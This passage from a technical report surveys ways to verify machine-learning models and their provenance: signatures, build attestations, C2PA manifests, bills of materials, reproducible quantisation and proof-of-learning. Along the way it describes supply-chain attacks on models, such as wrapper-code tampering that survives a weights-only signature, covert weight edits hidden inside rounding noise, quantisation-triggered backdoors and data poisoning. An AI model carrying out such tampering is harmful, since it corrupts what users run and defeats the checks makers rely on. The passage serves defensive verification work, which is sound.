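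Spoczynski and Melara also proposed hashing on GPUs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (October 2025). They write that it cuts the time to hash a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but unlike Gan and Ghodsi, they give no timings for individual models. Their figures for CPUs are also hard to reconcile. They say that hashing 100 GB can take several minutes, but also that hashing 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, or roughly 35 to 70 seconds per 100 GB. Hashing 100 GB in seconds on a GPU is plausible if the hashing is as fast as the transfer from main memory, which takes about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they give for that connection.

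The other overhead is small. In Gan and Ghodsi's tests, a signed statement with one digest for the whole model took up 558 bytes, and signing it took about 9 milliseconds. Most users who download a model once therefore have little reason to skip the check to save time.

### Who signs and who checks

Some large distributors have begun to sign models. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign the models in its NGC catalogue. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing software, says Google's Kaggle is adopting the standard too. Neither HiddenLayer nor Kliukovkin gives the number of signed models or the share of downloads that anyone verifies.

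Checking signatures seems to lag behind signing. Kliukovkin writes that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual", even for NVIDIA's signed models. An add-on that Red Hat distributes can check OMS signatures on a cluster, but only for jobs an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin's own proposal for KServe was still under review in July 2026. This gives Kliukovkin an interest in describing the gap as large, but it is easy to confirm that KServe, a widely used serving system, has no built-in check.

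On Hugging Face, users can compare a file's digest with the one on its page. The comparison catches a damaged download, but Gan and Ghodsi object that nobody can be certain such information is true.

### Signing the weights or the whole release

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. Much of a model's behaviour depends on small files that makers and users treat as editable, such as chat templates, settings and *wrapper code* (the scripts that prepare the model's input and format its answers).

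Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested what happens when the signature leaves these files out. For fifteen language and image-and-text models, they kept the weights unchanged but modified the wrapper code and an accompanying settings file so that the system altered the model's answers before the user saw them. For safety, they used harmless alterations, such as an added banner. A signature that covered only the weights or the software package remained valid because the signed files had not changed.

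Ordinary quality tests would have done little to detect the tampering. Accuracy on a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell from 91.3% to 90.8%. The model still gave nearly the same answers, and the alteration came afterwards.

If the maker signs the whole release and the user's system checks all of it before running the model, the system detects the changed files because they no longer match their digests. Arif and colleagues infer this from how signatures work, not from an experiment. The check works only if the files were clean when the maker signed them. They also write that open model hubs rarely apply whole-release signing, though they did not measure how often.

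One likely explanation is that people have legitimate reasons to edit these files. Even the openhubresearch mirror of Olmo 3 7B Think would fail a whole-release check because its tokenizer file was reformatted. A manifest with a digest for each file at least shows which file differs, so the user can examine it and decide whether to accept it.

Arif and colleagues propose a more tolerant check for wrapper code. Their program removes comments and standardises spacing before it computes the digest, so cosmetic edits pass. Ignoring too little blocks harmless edits, while ignoring too much may let a harmful one through. The program also records which version of the wrapper handled each request, which an ordinary signature check does not do.

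Sentry has a similar gap in coverage. It hashes the weights after they reach GPU memory, but it does not hash the chat template. A user who relies on Sentry for the weights still needs an ordinary file check for the rest of the release.

### Checking the bytes that the program loads

Checking a file doesn't protect a program that reads it again afterwards, because an attacker can replace the file between the check and the second read. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw.

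Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for image-generation models, had flaws of this kind in 2026. It checked a repository in one request and loaded from it in another. A repository that changed in between could pass the check with harmless content and then send different content to the user's machine. Version 0.38.0 fixed the flaws.

The underlying problem is that a name such as "the latest version of this model" can refer to different files from one moment to the next. Kliukovkin finds the same weakness in Kubernetes, the cluster software on which KServe runs. Security tools there can approve a job before it starts, but when the model comes from ordinary online storage, the job downloads the files only after approval, so the tools never inspect them. It is safer to download the files once, check that copy and load the model from it, or to compute the digest while downloading and refuse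 to start if the digest is wrong.

A local copy can still change after it has been checked. In Kliukovkin's design, the checked files sit in storage that other programs in the same job may be able to reach. If only the model server restarts, it reloads the files without a new check.

Spoczynski and Melara address the last stage of loading. If the main processor checks a model and then sends it to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory can alter the weights on the way. Hashing on the GPU is meant to detect such changes. But the sample code in their paper reads the file to compute its digest and then opens the same path again to load the model, so anyone able to replace the file between the two reads could defeat the check.

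Sentry hashes the copy in GPU memory that the model will use, which avoids the second read but means that the file is loaded before it is checked. Some model file formats can run code as they load, so a file in one of these formats might do damage before Sentry has computed a digest. It is safer to check such a file on disk first.

### What a valid signature leaves open

None of these checks shows that the signer is honest. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), a study of signed software tools for AI agents, notes that a signature "promises nothing about what those bytes do with the data they receive". The signature covers a hidden routine just as it covers the rest of the code.

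A signature does not show that a model's inputs were clean. A user needs a build attestation to learn which data and programs went into the model. Similarly, a volunteer's signature on a quantised copy does not prove that the copy came from the maker's original.

A public key, like a digest, is of little use if it comes from the same untrusted page as the file. A user who saved the maker's key from an earlier release can use it to verify a new release without relying on that page.

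## Records of how an artefact was made

A *build attestation* is a signed statement that a particular system produced a particular artefact by a stated process from listed inputs. For a fine-tuned model, the inputs are the base model, the training data and the training code, so a user can compare them with what the model's maker claims.

### The contents of a build attestation

Two open projects supply a common format for these records. in-toto is a framework for signed claims about the steps of a software supply chain. It defines the outer statement, which ties a claim to an artefact by the artefact's digest. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a Linux Foundation project, defines the claim inside that statement, which describes the build.

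Suppose a company rents a training service to fine-tune Olmo 3 7B Instruct on its customer-support chats. The invented record below is simplified, with shortened digests and with plain names instead of the web addresses a real record would use.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "support-model", "digest": { "sha256": "9c41...e7" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
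    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning job v2",
      "externalParameters": { "script": "finetune.py", "epochs": "3" },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "Olmo-3-7B-Instruct", "digest": { "sha256": "51b0...3a" } },
        { "name": "support-chats", "digest": { "sha256": "d27e...90" } },
        { "name": "training-code", "digest": { "gitCommit": "7fa3...c1" } }
      ]
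    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "Example Cloud training service" }
    }
  }
}
```

The *subject* is the output, here the finished model. The *build type* identifies the build procedure, and the *external parameters* are the values that the customer supplied to it. SLSA treats these values as untrusted, because anyone who can set them can change the result, and it requires verifiers to check them. A record may also include internal parameters, which the platform sets and which verifiers can skip because they already trust the platform. The *resolved dependencies* are the artefacts that the job fetched.

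The *builder* is the platform that ran the job and wrote the record. SLSA's definition includes everything that has to be trustworthy for the record to be true, including the hardware and the people who run the service.

Even an honest builder may not have verified every field. Under SLSA, platforms should document which fields come unchecked from the customer's job. For example, the dataset's digest is an observation if Example Cloud downloads the chats and hashes them itself, but only a declaration if the customer's script fetches the chats during the run and reports the digest. The digest looks the same in the record either way, so a verifier needs the platform's documentation to tell which it is.

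### Checking an attestation against a policy

A verifier has to decide in advance what an acceptable record looks like. The procedure in SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* begins with a list of recognised builders and the highest level of assurance that the verifier will grant each one. For the support model, the company might then require four things:

1. The signer may sign for this builder. GitHub, for example, can sign for its own build service but not for Google's.
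2. The digest of the downloaded model matches the subject. Otherwise an attacker could attach the genuine record of some other model.
3. The build type and external parameters have the expected values, and no unfamiliar parameter appears. A setting called "extraData" would fail.
4. The base model, dataset and code have approved digests.

The verifier can work back through the provenance graph by repeating the process for each input with its own attestation. in-toto also supports policies for a whole chain. A pipeline's owner can specify who may carry out each step and in what order, as Spoczynski and colleagues explain. The company could require that Ai2 trained the base model, Example Cloud fine-tuned it and its own staff quantised it, and reject the model if a step was skipped.

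The assurance levels depend on how hard the record is to forge. At Build Level 1 a record exists, but an intruder inside the build job can easily fake it. At Level 2 the platform signs the record. At Level 3 the platform signs it outside the job and isolates jobs from one another. The conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* suggest testing for Level 3 by asking whether an attacker who fully controls a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. The attacker can do so if the job has access to the signing key. This matters for machine learning because training jobs run so much third-party code, any of which could be malicious.

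A build record shows which version of the source code a platform used, but not how that code got into the repository. Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore adds a Source Track, whose levels cover the code's history and the controls on changes to it.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for how much to believe a record *e*:

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

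The verifier accepts only those claimed properties that the record's source is in a position to establish. Under Koch's strict version of this rule, the verifier rejects the whole record if it claims anything more. Example Cloud can establish which dataset digest went into a run, but not that the dataset is free of poison, so the verifier would reject an attestation from Example Cloud that claimed both.

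### The Ultralytics releases of December 2024

An attack on Ultralytics, a Python package for training and running image-recognition models, tested these records in practice. The attackers published four malicious versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public repository for Python software. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two rounds of the attack, which had different attestations.

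The project used *Trusted Publishing*, in which PyPI accepts releases from a designated build workflow that logs in with short-lived credentials. The workflow ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, and its publishing software produced attestations that Sigstore's public log recorded.

In the first round, the attacker tampered with the workflow's cache, a store of files that the workflow reuses. The genuine workflow then built the malicious code into the package and published it with valid attestations. A policy that checked only for the right project, workflow and signer would have accepted these releases.

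PyPI reports that the attestations still narrowed the investigators' search considerably, because they showed that the releases had come through the project's own workflow and not from someone with a stolen upload token. The malicious code was therefore either in the source repository or had entered during the build, and further investigation led to the cache.

A full SLSA record might not have exposed the cache either. SLSA treats a build's exchanges with the platform's caches as part of the trusted platform and does not normally list them among the inputs. Level 3 isolation is supposed to prevent one job from affecting another this way, so protection would have come from the platform's design rather than anything a verifier could read in the record.

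In the second round, the attacker found an old upload token that the project had never revoked and used it to publish directly to PyPI. These releases had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository. An installer that expected attestations from Ultralytics could have rejected the releases, but PyPI described such checks as something tools had yet to adopt.

The security company Snyk reports in *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 appeared on 4 and 5 December, and 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 on 7 December, when the attacker bypassed GitHub Actions. PyPI's analysis does not match version numbers to rounds, but the two accounts together imply that the first pair carried valid attestations and the second pair carried none. Version 8.3.41 was available for about 12 hours and 8.3.42 for one.

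PyPI advises projects to avoid shared caches when building releases and to pin the exact version and digest of every dependency. It also proposes treating a token as ready for revocation if it goes unused while the project keeps publishing by the newer method.

### C2PA manifests for models and datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for recording the origin and editing of photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the format to models and datasets. As in VAMP, a dataset's manifest usually goes in a separate file, here called a sidecar.

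The manifest lists the artefact's *ingredients*, such as a base model and a fine-tuning dataset, with a digest of each. C2PA also recommends a manifest for each intermediate checkpoint that lists the previous checkpoint and the data used since then. For Olmo 3, this would produce a chain of manifests covering every stage of training.

For datasets, the guidance suggests separate digests for the parts used in training, testing and evaluation. An attacker can poison a model without altering any examples, by changing how the maker divides the data or the order in which the training program reads it. A single digest of the whole dataset would not reveal a change in the division.

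Some models are awkward to describe, such as a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that works only with the base model it was trained for. C2PA allows a maker to record the pair as one fine-tuned model or as two models working together, but it does not yet give guidance on representing a group of models. Two honest makers could therefore describe the same system differently, and a program that compares manifests would have to recognise both descriptions.

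Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto cannot represent models with several parents, such as a checkpoint made by averaging two others. This seems too strong, because SLSA's list of dependencies can hold any number of entries. Their objection is more convincing for release decisions. A maker who loosens a safety threshold may ship a different checkpoint without changing any training input, and a record of the training run would not show the change.

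C2PA manifests and SLSA attestations also differ in the source of their claims. In SLSA, the build platform records what it did. A basic C2PA manifest contains the signer's account of the ingredients, though the signer can add an attestation about the software and devices involved.

A well-formed manifest can contain wrong digests. The guidance's example manifest, for a model that outlines brain tumours, gives the same SHA-256 digest for the file describing the network's structure, the file holding its weights and the training dataset. These digests are presumably placeholders, since three different files would not share one. A program that checked only the format would still accept them, and only someone who recomputed the digests from the files would find the error.

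### How Atlas records a training run

Atlas, the framework from Intel, stores its records in C2PA's format and uses hardware to make them harder to falsify. Spoczynski and colleagues set seven requirements for it:

| Requirement | How Atlas tries to meet it |
|---|---|
| R1: verifiers can detect changes to artefacts | It records a digest of every input and output |
| R2: every processing step leaves an authenticated record | It signs a record at the end of each step |
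| R3: verifiers can trace a model's lineage and notice missing or reordered steps | Each record contains the digests of its inputs' records |
| R4: outsiders cannot interfere with a running job | The job runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE) |
| R5: makers control who sees their data and models | The TEE hides them from the training provider, and Atlas can encrypt the output |
| R6: the framework works with any pipeline | A helper program runs beside the pipeline and observes it |
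| R7: the extra cost is low | Atlas stores earlier results and rechecks only what has changed |

If Example Cloud used Atlas for the support model, it would install an *attestation client* alongside the training job. The client hashes the base model, the chats and the code, and has the *verification service* check them. The service first confirms that the expected parties signed the inputs' records and that the digests match known good values. It then examines the hardware-backed evidence that earlier steps ran as expected, and follows the chain of records back as far as the verifier's policy requires.

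During training, the client monitors changes to the weights and settings. When the job ends, the client signs a record of the inputs, the output and the system that ran the job. The *transparency service* keeps this record in an append-only log, with the known good values. The log is a Merkle tree, so altering an old entry changes the digest at the top.

The TEE is needed because Example Cloud owns the machines, so an administrator could otherwise alter the job while it ran or write a false record afterwards. The prototype uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine from the other software on the same computer. Before training starts, the hardware measures the firmware and software inside the protected area, and the client checks these measurements. The client signs the final record with a key that the TEE generated, so the administrator cannot produce the same signature from an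 ordinary machine. However, the measurements only identify the software and don't show whether it is safe. If the approved training script contains a backdoor, the TEE will still run it as written and sign an accurate record.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, an older language model that many companies still use to classify text. The other ran on Intel Xeon processors and adapted bge-reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The tests covered versions of the reranker built on Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B. Each of the reranker's training examples combined a search query with a relevant and an irrelevant text.

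Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in every test. For BERT, most of this overhead came from writing manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size. Storing earlier results and running checks in parallel reduced verification time by up to 50%.

Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are preliminary. They do not report running times or separate results for the two jobs, and they do not say whether the baseline run was already inside a TEE. If it was, the 8% leaves out the overhead of the TEE itself, which added up to 10% to the fine-tuning of models such as Llama 2 in work they cite by Chrapek and colleagues. The total overhead could then be about twice as high.

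The tests of Atlas measured speed and compatibility. Spoczynski and colleagues report no trial in which someone tried to swap a dataset or skip a step, so the claim that Atlas would catch this rests on its design. The prototype also builds the verification service into the same helper program as the attestation client. The full design separates them so that a customer can check the provider's work without relying on software at the provider's site.

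Atlas also does not yet cover a training run like Olmo 3's. Large models are trained mostly on GPUs, but TDX protects the main processor and its memory. Atlas secures data transfers between the main processor and the GPUs, but Spoczynski and colleagues look to newer GPUs with their own protected mode for fuller coverage. They leave coordinating TEEs across many machines to future work. In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus judged that hardware attestation did not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

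### Bills of materials

An attestation describes one processing step, whereas a bill of materials lists what a finished product contains. Software companies already use such lists to find which products include a faulty library. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the list to models, datasets, licences and documentation. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. A bill of materials may be unsigned, and C2PA warns that an attacker can edit an ordinary SPDX 2.3 file, including its checksums.

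Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, examined how much of this information is available. In July 2026 they reported on 97,940 models, which they had selected from 2.9 million on Hugging Face because each had more than 100 downloads. They ran a tool from OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, that reads a model's page and files and generates a bill in CycloneDX format. They then counted which fields the tool had filled:

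| Field | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Format, format version, serial number, bill version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use; information about training | 0% |

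The average bill scored 54.31 out of 100, and none scored above 68.7. The required structural fields were complete, the metadata fields were 40% complete, and the model-card fields, which describe the model's data, behaviour and limits, were 19.51% complete.

Part of this pattern comes from the tool. The tool, not the models' makers, generated these bills, and it can supply required fields such as the format and serial number without the makers' help. The perfect score for required fields, worth 20 of the 100 points, therefore shows only that the tool works. The zeros may also come from the tool. It is hard to believe that none of 97,940 model pages mentions an intended use, so the tool probably does not extract it. Metadata completeness was also almost identical for every model, because the tool nearly always filled the same two of the five fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the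 tool's extraction method may influence which fields appear.

The dataset figure is more informative because it varies with how carefully people document their models. Among models that cite a research paper, 64.93% also declare a dataset, compared with 35.35% of the rest. Better declarations would have helped when illegal images were found in LAION-5B and nobody could list the models trained on it. They would do less to reveal tampering, since a name without a digest does not distinguish a clean dataset from an altered one.

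A bill of materials is more reliable when a program creates it during training. Erfan and colleagues describe one such system, AIBoMGen, which records digests of the inputs and details of the machine as the job runs, then signs the result. A tool that reads the model page afterwards can only repeat what the page and files show or make inferences from it. Koch describes another generator that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so readers can judge each entry separately.

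### Missing records and omitted inputs

How much a missing record matters depends on how often honest makers leave it out. About 61% of the models that Erfan and colleagues studied lack a dataset entry, and presumably nearly all of those models are clean. Even if every tampered model lacked the entry too, a missing entry would multiply the odds of tampering by only 1/0.61, or about 1.6. A suspicion of 1 in 1,000 would rise to 1.6 in 1,000, which is hardly worth acting on.

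The second pair of Ultralytics releases was different because the project's build workflow normally produced attestations. If a project attests 99 of every 100 honest releases and attackers with a stolen token can attest none, a missing attestation multiplies the odds of tampering by 100. An organisation can make a missing record similarly strong evidence by requiring one from every supplier, but it then has to turn away suppliers that have innocent reasons for disclosing little. Cesarano and Monperrus list several such reasons, including data licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets and fear of legal liability.

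An incomplete record is harder to notice than a missing one. SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters at Level 3, but only a "best effort" at listing dependencies. If the support model's training script fetched another file during the run, Example Cloud, even if honest, might issue a record that omits it.

Atlas narrows this gap by measuring every input that passes through its client. Spoczynski and colleagues expect this to expose undeclared dependencies, and it should, provided the input enters the pipeline under its own name. Measuring cannot reveal poisoned examples that were already in the support chats when the client hashed them.

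The company's policy can also fail if Example Cloud helps to falsify the run, because the false record then carries the signature that the company trusts. A TEE makes this harder because the provider must also defeat the hardware. A verifier who does not want to rely on the provider or its hardware has to repeat the work or obtain a mathematical proof that it was done as described.

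## Repeating or proving the work that produced an artefact

*Re-derivation* means repeating a processing step from its declared inputs and comparing the result with the published artefact. If the two match, a verifier does not have to trust whoever carried out the step. Quantisation is a good candidate because it runs on a desktop computer. Training takes far more computation to repeat and rarely gives the same weights twice, so the methods for checking it are less direct.

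### What a quantiser's signature leaves out

Even if LM Studio Community signed its quantised copy of Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Ai2 signed the full-precision weights, neither signature would show that the copy was made from those weights. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign an altered copy.

To test the connection, a verifier quantises the signed weights again and compares digests. This requires every input that affects the output. Liu and Tsai write the published file *Q* as

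Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

*T* is the conversion and *W* the full-precision weights. The recipe *θ* sets how many bits each part of the model gets. *C* is an optional *importance matrix*, a set of statistics collected by running the model on sample text. The conversion program uses it to determine which weights need the most accuracy. *M* covers the tokenizer, chat template and descriptive data. *E* is the build environment, which consists of the conversion program's version, the compiler and settings used to build it, and the type of processor.

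Not every user has to do this work. Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of all these inputs, and that independent rebuilders publish their results in a public transparency log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy, provided that honest rebuilds always agree. There is a precedent for such agreement in ordinary software. After a decade of work, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, produce the same bytes when rebuilt under different conditions.

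### The 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai selected the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weight file, leaving 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, preferably the popular 4-bit type Q4_K_M, and read its header, the descriptive part at the start. They checked whether a stranger could obtain the weights and any importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the program version and the build environment.

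None of the 198 recorded enough to rebuild the file bit for bit. For 148 of them, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the record of the version and environment was missing. That count is generous because it includes any repository whose stated base model has public weights, which for a fine-tuned model may be the parent's weights. If the repository itself must contain a full-precision file, the count falls to 111.

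The zero is partly due to the GGUF file format, which has no field for the build environment, so no header could have passed. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the 198 model pages. Nineteen listed the release of llama.cpp, the conversion program, and 18 of those followed two publishers' standard templates. No page listed the compiler or the type of processor used for the conversion.

When a record is missing, a verifier can still try to rebuild a file by guessing the environment and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository offers a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix, and 4-bit and 8-bit versions. They compared the files *tensor* by tensor (a tensor is one of the arrays of numbers that make up the weights) because llama.cpp writes irrelevant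 details, such as local file paths, into the header.

The table shows how many tensors matched exactly, first with only the information on the model page and then with two more settings. x86 and arm64 are the two main processor families.

| File | x86, model page only | x86, both settings | arm64, both settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 each | All | All |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | All | All |
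| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 each | All | 334 of 335 each |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | All | All | All |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | 141 of 339 | 141 of 339 |

The model page alone was enough to match one of the eight files. With both settings, seven matched on x86 and five on arm64.

One of the two settings was the recipe. The label Q4_K_M stands for a standard mix of precisions, but bartowski had kept some tensors at higher precision without mentioning it on the page. The file's header lists the type of each tensor, so a verifier can copy the recipe from there. The verifier then accepts the publisher's choice of precision, but every stored weight must still follow from the source. Liu and Tsai tried all 23 quantised versions available for the smallest model. None matched when they used the label alone, but all 23 matched on x86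 when they used the recipe.

The other setting was *floating-point contraction*, which lets a program compute *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, instead of rounding after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 with one rounding and 0.01 with two. Most GGUF formats store a block of weights as small whole numbers that share a scale, and llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. If two scales are almost equally good, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and so change the stored numbers.

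In a test with a recent release of llama.cpp, the default arm64 build used contraction and the default x86 build did not. Their outputs differed for three of four file types. Turning contraction off made the outputs identical on both processors for all four types. In the one quality test, on a model with 1.5 billion weights, turning it off raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn contraction off by default was still open in September 2026.

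The remaining mismatches have different causes. The 4-bit Qwen2.5 file came from an older release that adapts to the machine it is compiled on, and none of the six configurations Liu and Tsai tried reproduced the publisher's. The two 8-bit files that matched in all but one tensor on arm64 contain blocks of zeros, which the two processors encode differently although the values are equal.

Liu and Tsai also recomputed an importance matrix from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but quantising with the new matrix changed 141 of 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact matrix, with its digest.

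These rebuilds started from bartowski's own full-precision GGUF files, not from the model makers' releases. A dishonest quantiser could alter the weights while converting a release to GGUF, so a verifier has to repeat that step too. Liu and Tsai did so for one other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and matched bartowski's full-precision file bit for bit.

### How rounding differences can hide tampering

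If rebuilds can differ without tampering, a mismatch no longer proves tampering, and the verifier has to judge whether the differences look benign. Liu and Tsai measured benign differences in a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights. Switching contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored 4-bit number by one step moved the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far.

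A check that counts the larger changes can therefore detect randomly scattered edits, but only if there are enough of them. A verifier who does not know the build environment must tolerate the largest difference between honest builds, so about two million edits could go undetected, just under 0.2% of the 1.1 billion weights stored in that format. If the verifier knows which two environments to compare, that number falls to about 200,000.

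An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai changed the numbers that represent a single token, each by too little for the check to detect, and got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The method worked on two of the three prompts they tried. They conclude that verifiers should rely on exact rebuilding, where changing a single bit changes the digest.

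Exact rebuilding does not help if the full-precision weights are malicious. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called Mind the Gap, in which someone prepares weights that behave normally at full precision but harmfully once quantised. Even an honest quantiser then produces a harmful file, and every rebuild reproduces it exactly. The same applies to an importance matrix that a dishonest quantiser has chosen to do damage. The manifest specifies which matrix was used, but a matching rebuild does not show that the matrix is harmless.

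The rebuilding trial was also narrow. All the files came from one publisher, nearly all were from the Qwen family, and the tests covered only llama.cpp's conversion on CPUs. Tools that quantise on GPUs may not give repeatable results.

### Rebuilding a random sample

A verifier might hope to save work by rebuilding only some blocks, chosen at random. Suppose an attacker has altered *m* of the *N* blocks in a file and the verifier makes *k* random draws, so that the same block can come up twice. The probability of finding at least one altered block is

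P = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

Each draw misses the altered blocks with probability 1 − *m*/*N*, and all *k* draws miss them with that probability raised to the power *k*. With 10 altered blocks in 10,000, a draw misses 99.9% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, 0.999^*k* has to fall to 0.05, so

k = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If the verifier never draws the same block twice, about 2,590 checks are enough, which is still a quarter of the file. The number of checks needed depends heavily on how many blocks the attacker changed. If the attacker altered 100 blocks, 299 draws would be enough, but if only one was altered, the verifier would have to rebuild 9,500 of the 10,000 blocks even without repeats.

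Liu and Tsai apply the same reasoning to a quantised model with 7 billion weights, which has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 100 altered blocks, a verifier would need to check about 810,000 blocks, or 3% of the file. But the verifier also has to confirm that the source weights for those blocks are genuine. If the source file has only one digest, the verifier must download all 14 GB to do this, and it then makes more sense to rebuild the whole quantised model. Sampling is more useful for training, where repeating each step takes a lot of computation.

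### Re-running parts of a training run

A training run is hard to check by repeating it from start to finish, even with enough compute. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and then repeated the run with the same starting weights and order of examples. The final weights differed by about 95% of the distance between two independently trained models, because small random variations in the hardware and low-level software built up over thousands of steps. When they repeated one step at a time from saved weights, the error stayed near 0.1% of that distance.

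*Proof-of-learning* therefore checks short stretches of training. The trainer logs the weights every *k* steps. The log also records which examples were used in each step, digests of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer signs the log and can timestamp it, so that nobody else can later claim to have published it first.

The verifier first checks the starting weights, which should look random in the way the trainer claims or, if the trainer started from an existing model, come with their own proof. The verifier then loads a checkpoint from the log, repeats the next *k* steps and compares the result with the next logged checkpoint. The two will not be identical, so the verifier accepts any distance below a set tolerance. For each pass through the data, the verifier repeats the stretches in which the weights changed most, because a forger's shortcuts are most likely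 to show there.

How much computation and storage this takes depends on how often the trainer saves the weights. The ResNet-20 run had 200 passes of 390 steps each. If the trainer saved every 39 steps and the verifier repeated one stretch per pass, the verifier would redo a tenth of the training, and the trainer would have to keep 2,000 checkpoints. For a model the size of Olmo 3 7B Think, 2,000 checkpoints would take up about 29 TB. The larger of the two networks Jia and colleagues tested, ResNet-50, has only about 23 million weights.

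Researchers have since published ways to forge logs that pass these checks without the full training, and later schemes respond by no longer letting the trainer choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, do this in a scheme they call *proof-of-training-data*. The trainer hands over the full dataset, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. A random seed *s* determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples, and the trainer has to compute it from the data:

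s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

*H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the examples, ∘ joins the pieces, and *r* is a number the trainer picks so that several runs on the same data can differ. Changing one bit of one example gives an unrelated seed. A trainer who later invents a false dataset gets a different seed and so an unrelated order, which will not fit the checkpoints.

A model predicts examples unusually well just after training on them, and the verifier uses this to test the fit. Choi and colleagues measure the effect by subtracting the model's error on an example from its average error on data it wasn't trained on. In an honest run, the difference jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then slowly declines. Invented checkpoints do not show the jump. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. If a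 stretch of training looks suspicious, the verifier repeats it, which takes additional computing.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The memorisation test could detect when the trainer had skipped as little as 5% of the data claimed for a stretch of training. It cannot detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which examples to test. But undeclared data can make the weights change by an unusual amount. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of undeclared data, mostly program code, to a single stretch, the change stood out, and repeating the stretch confirmed the discrepancy.

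That 5% was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so cannot spot inserted backdoors. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training for Olmo 3's assistants, because its training data does not exist before the run begins. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling proof-of-learning to large models and making it robust against adversaries as unsolved.

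### Making training exactly repeatable

Allowing a tolerance when checking repeated training leaves room for tampering, as it does in quantisation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance by making training repeatable bit for bit. The approach is "optimistic" because the customer accepts the model unless an auditor repeats the training and disputes the result.

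The main obstacle is that different types of GPU give slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer calculate at a higher precision than the model needs and round the intermediate results, which removes most of the small differences. A value very close to a rounding boundary could still be rounded either way, so the trainer logs the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for ResNet-50 and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning.

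For a run like this, a mismatch after retraining is evidence of error or tampering. But the trainer has to adopt the method before the run starts, and the auditor has to repeat all of the training. Srivastava and colleagues report that the method needs much less storage and time than systems that use cryptographic proofs, but Olmo 3 7B has about 60 times as many weights as the GPT-2 model they tested.

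### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

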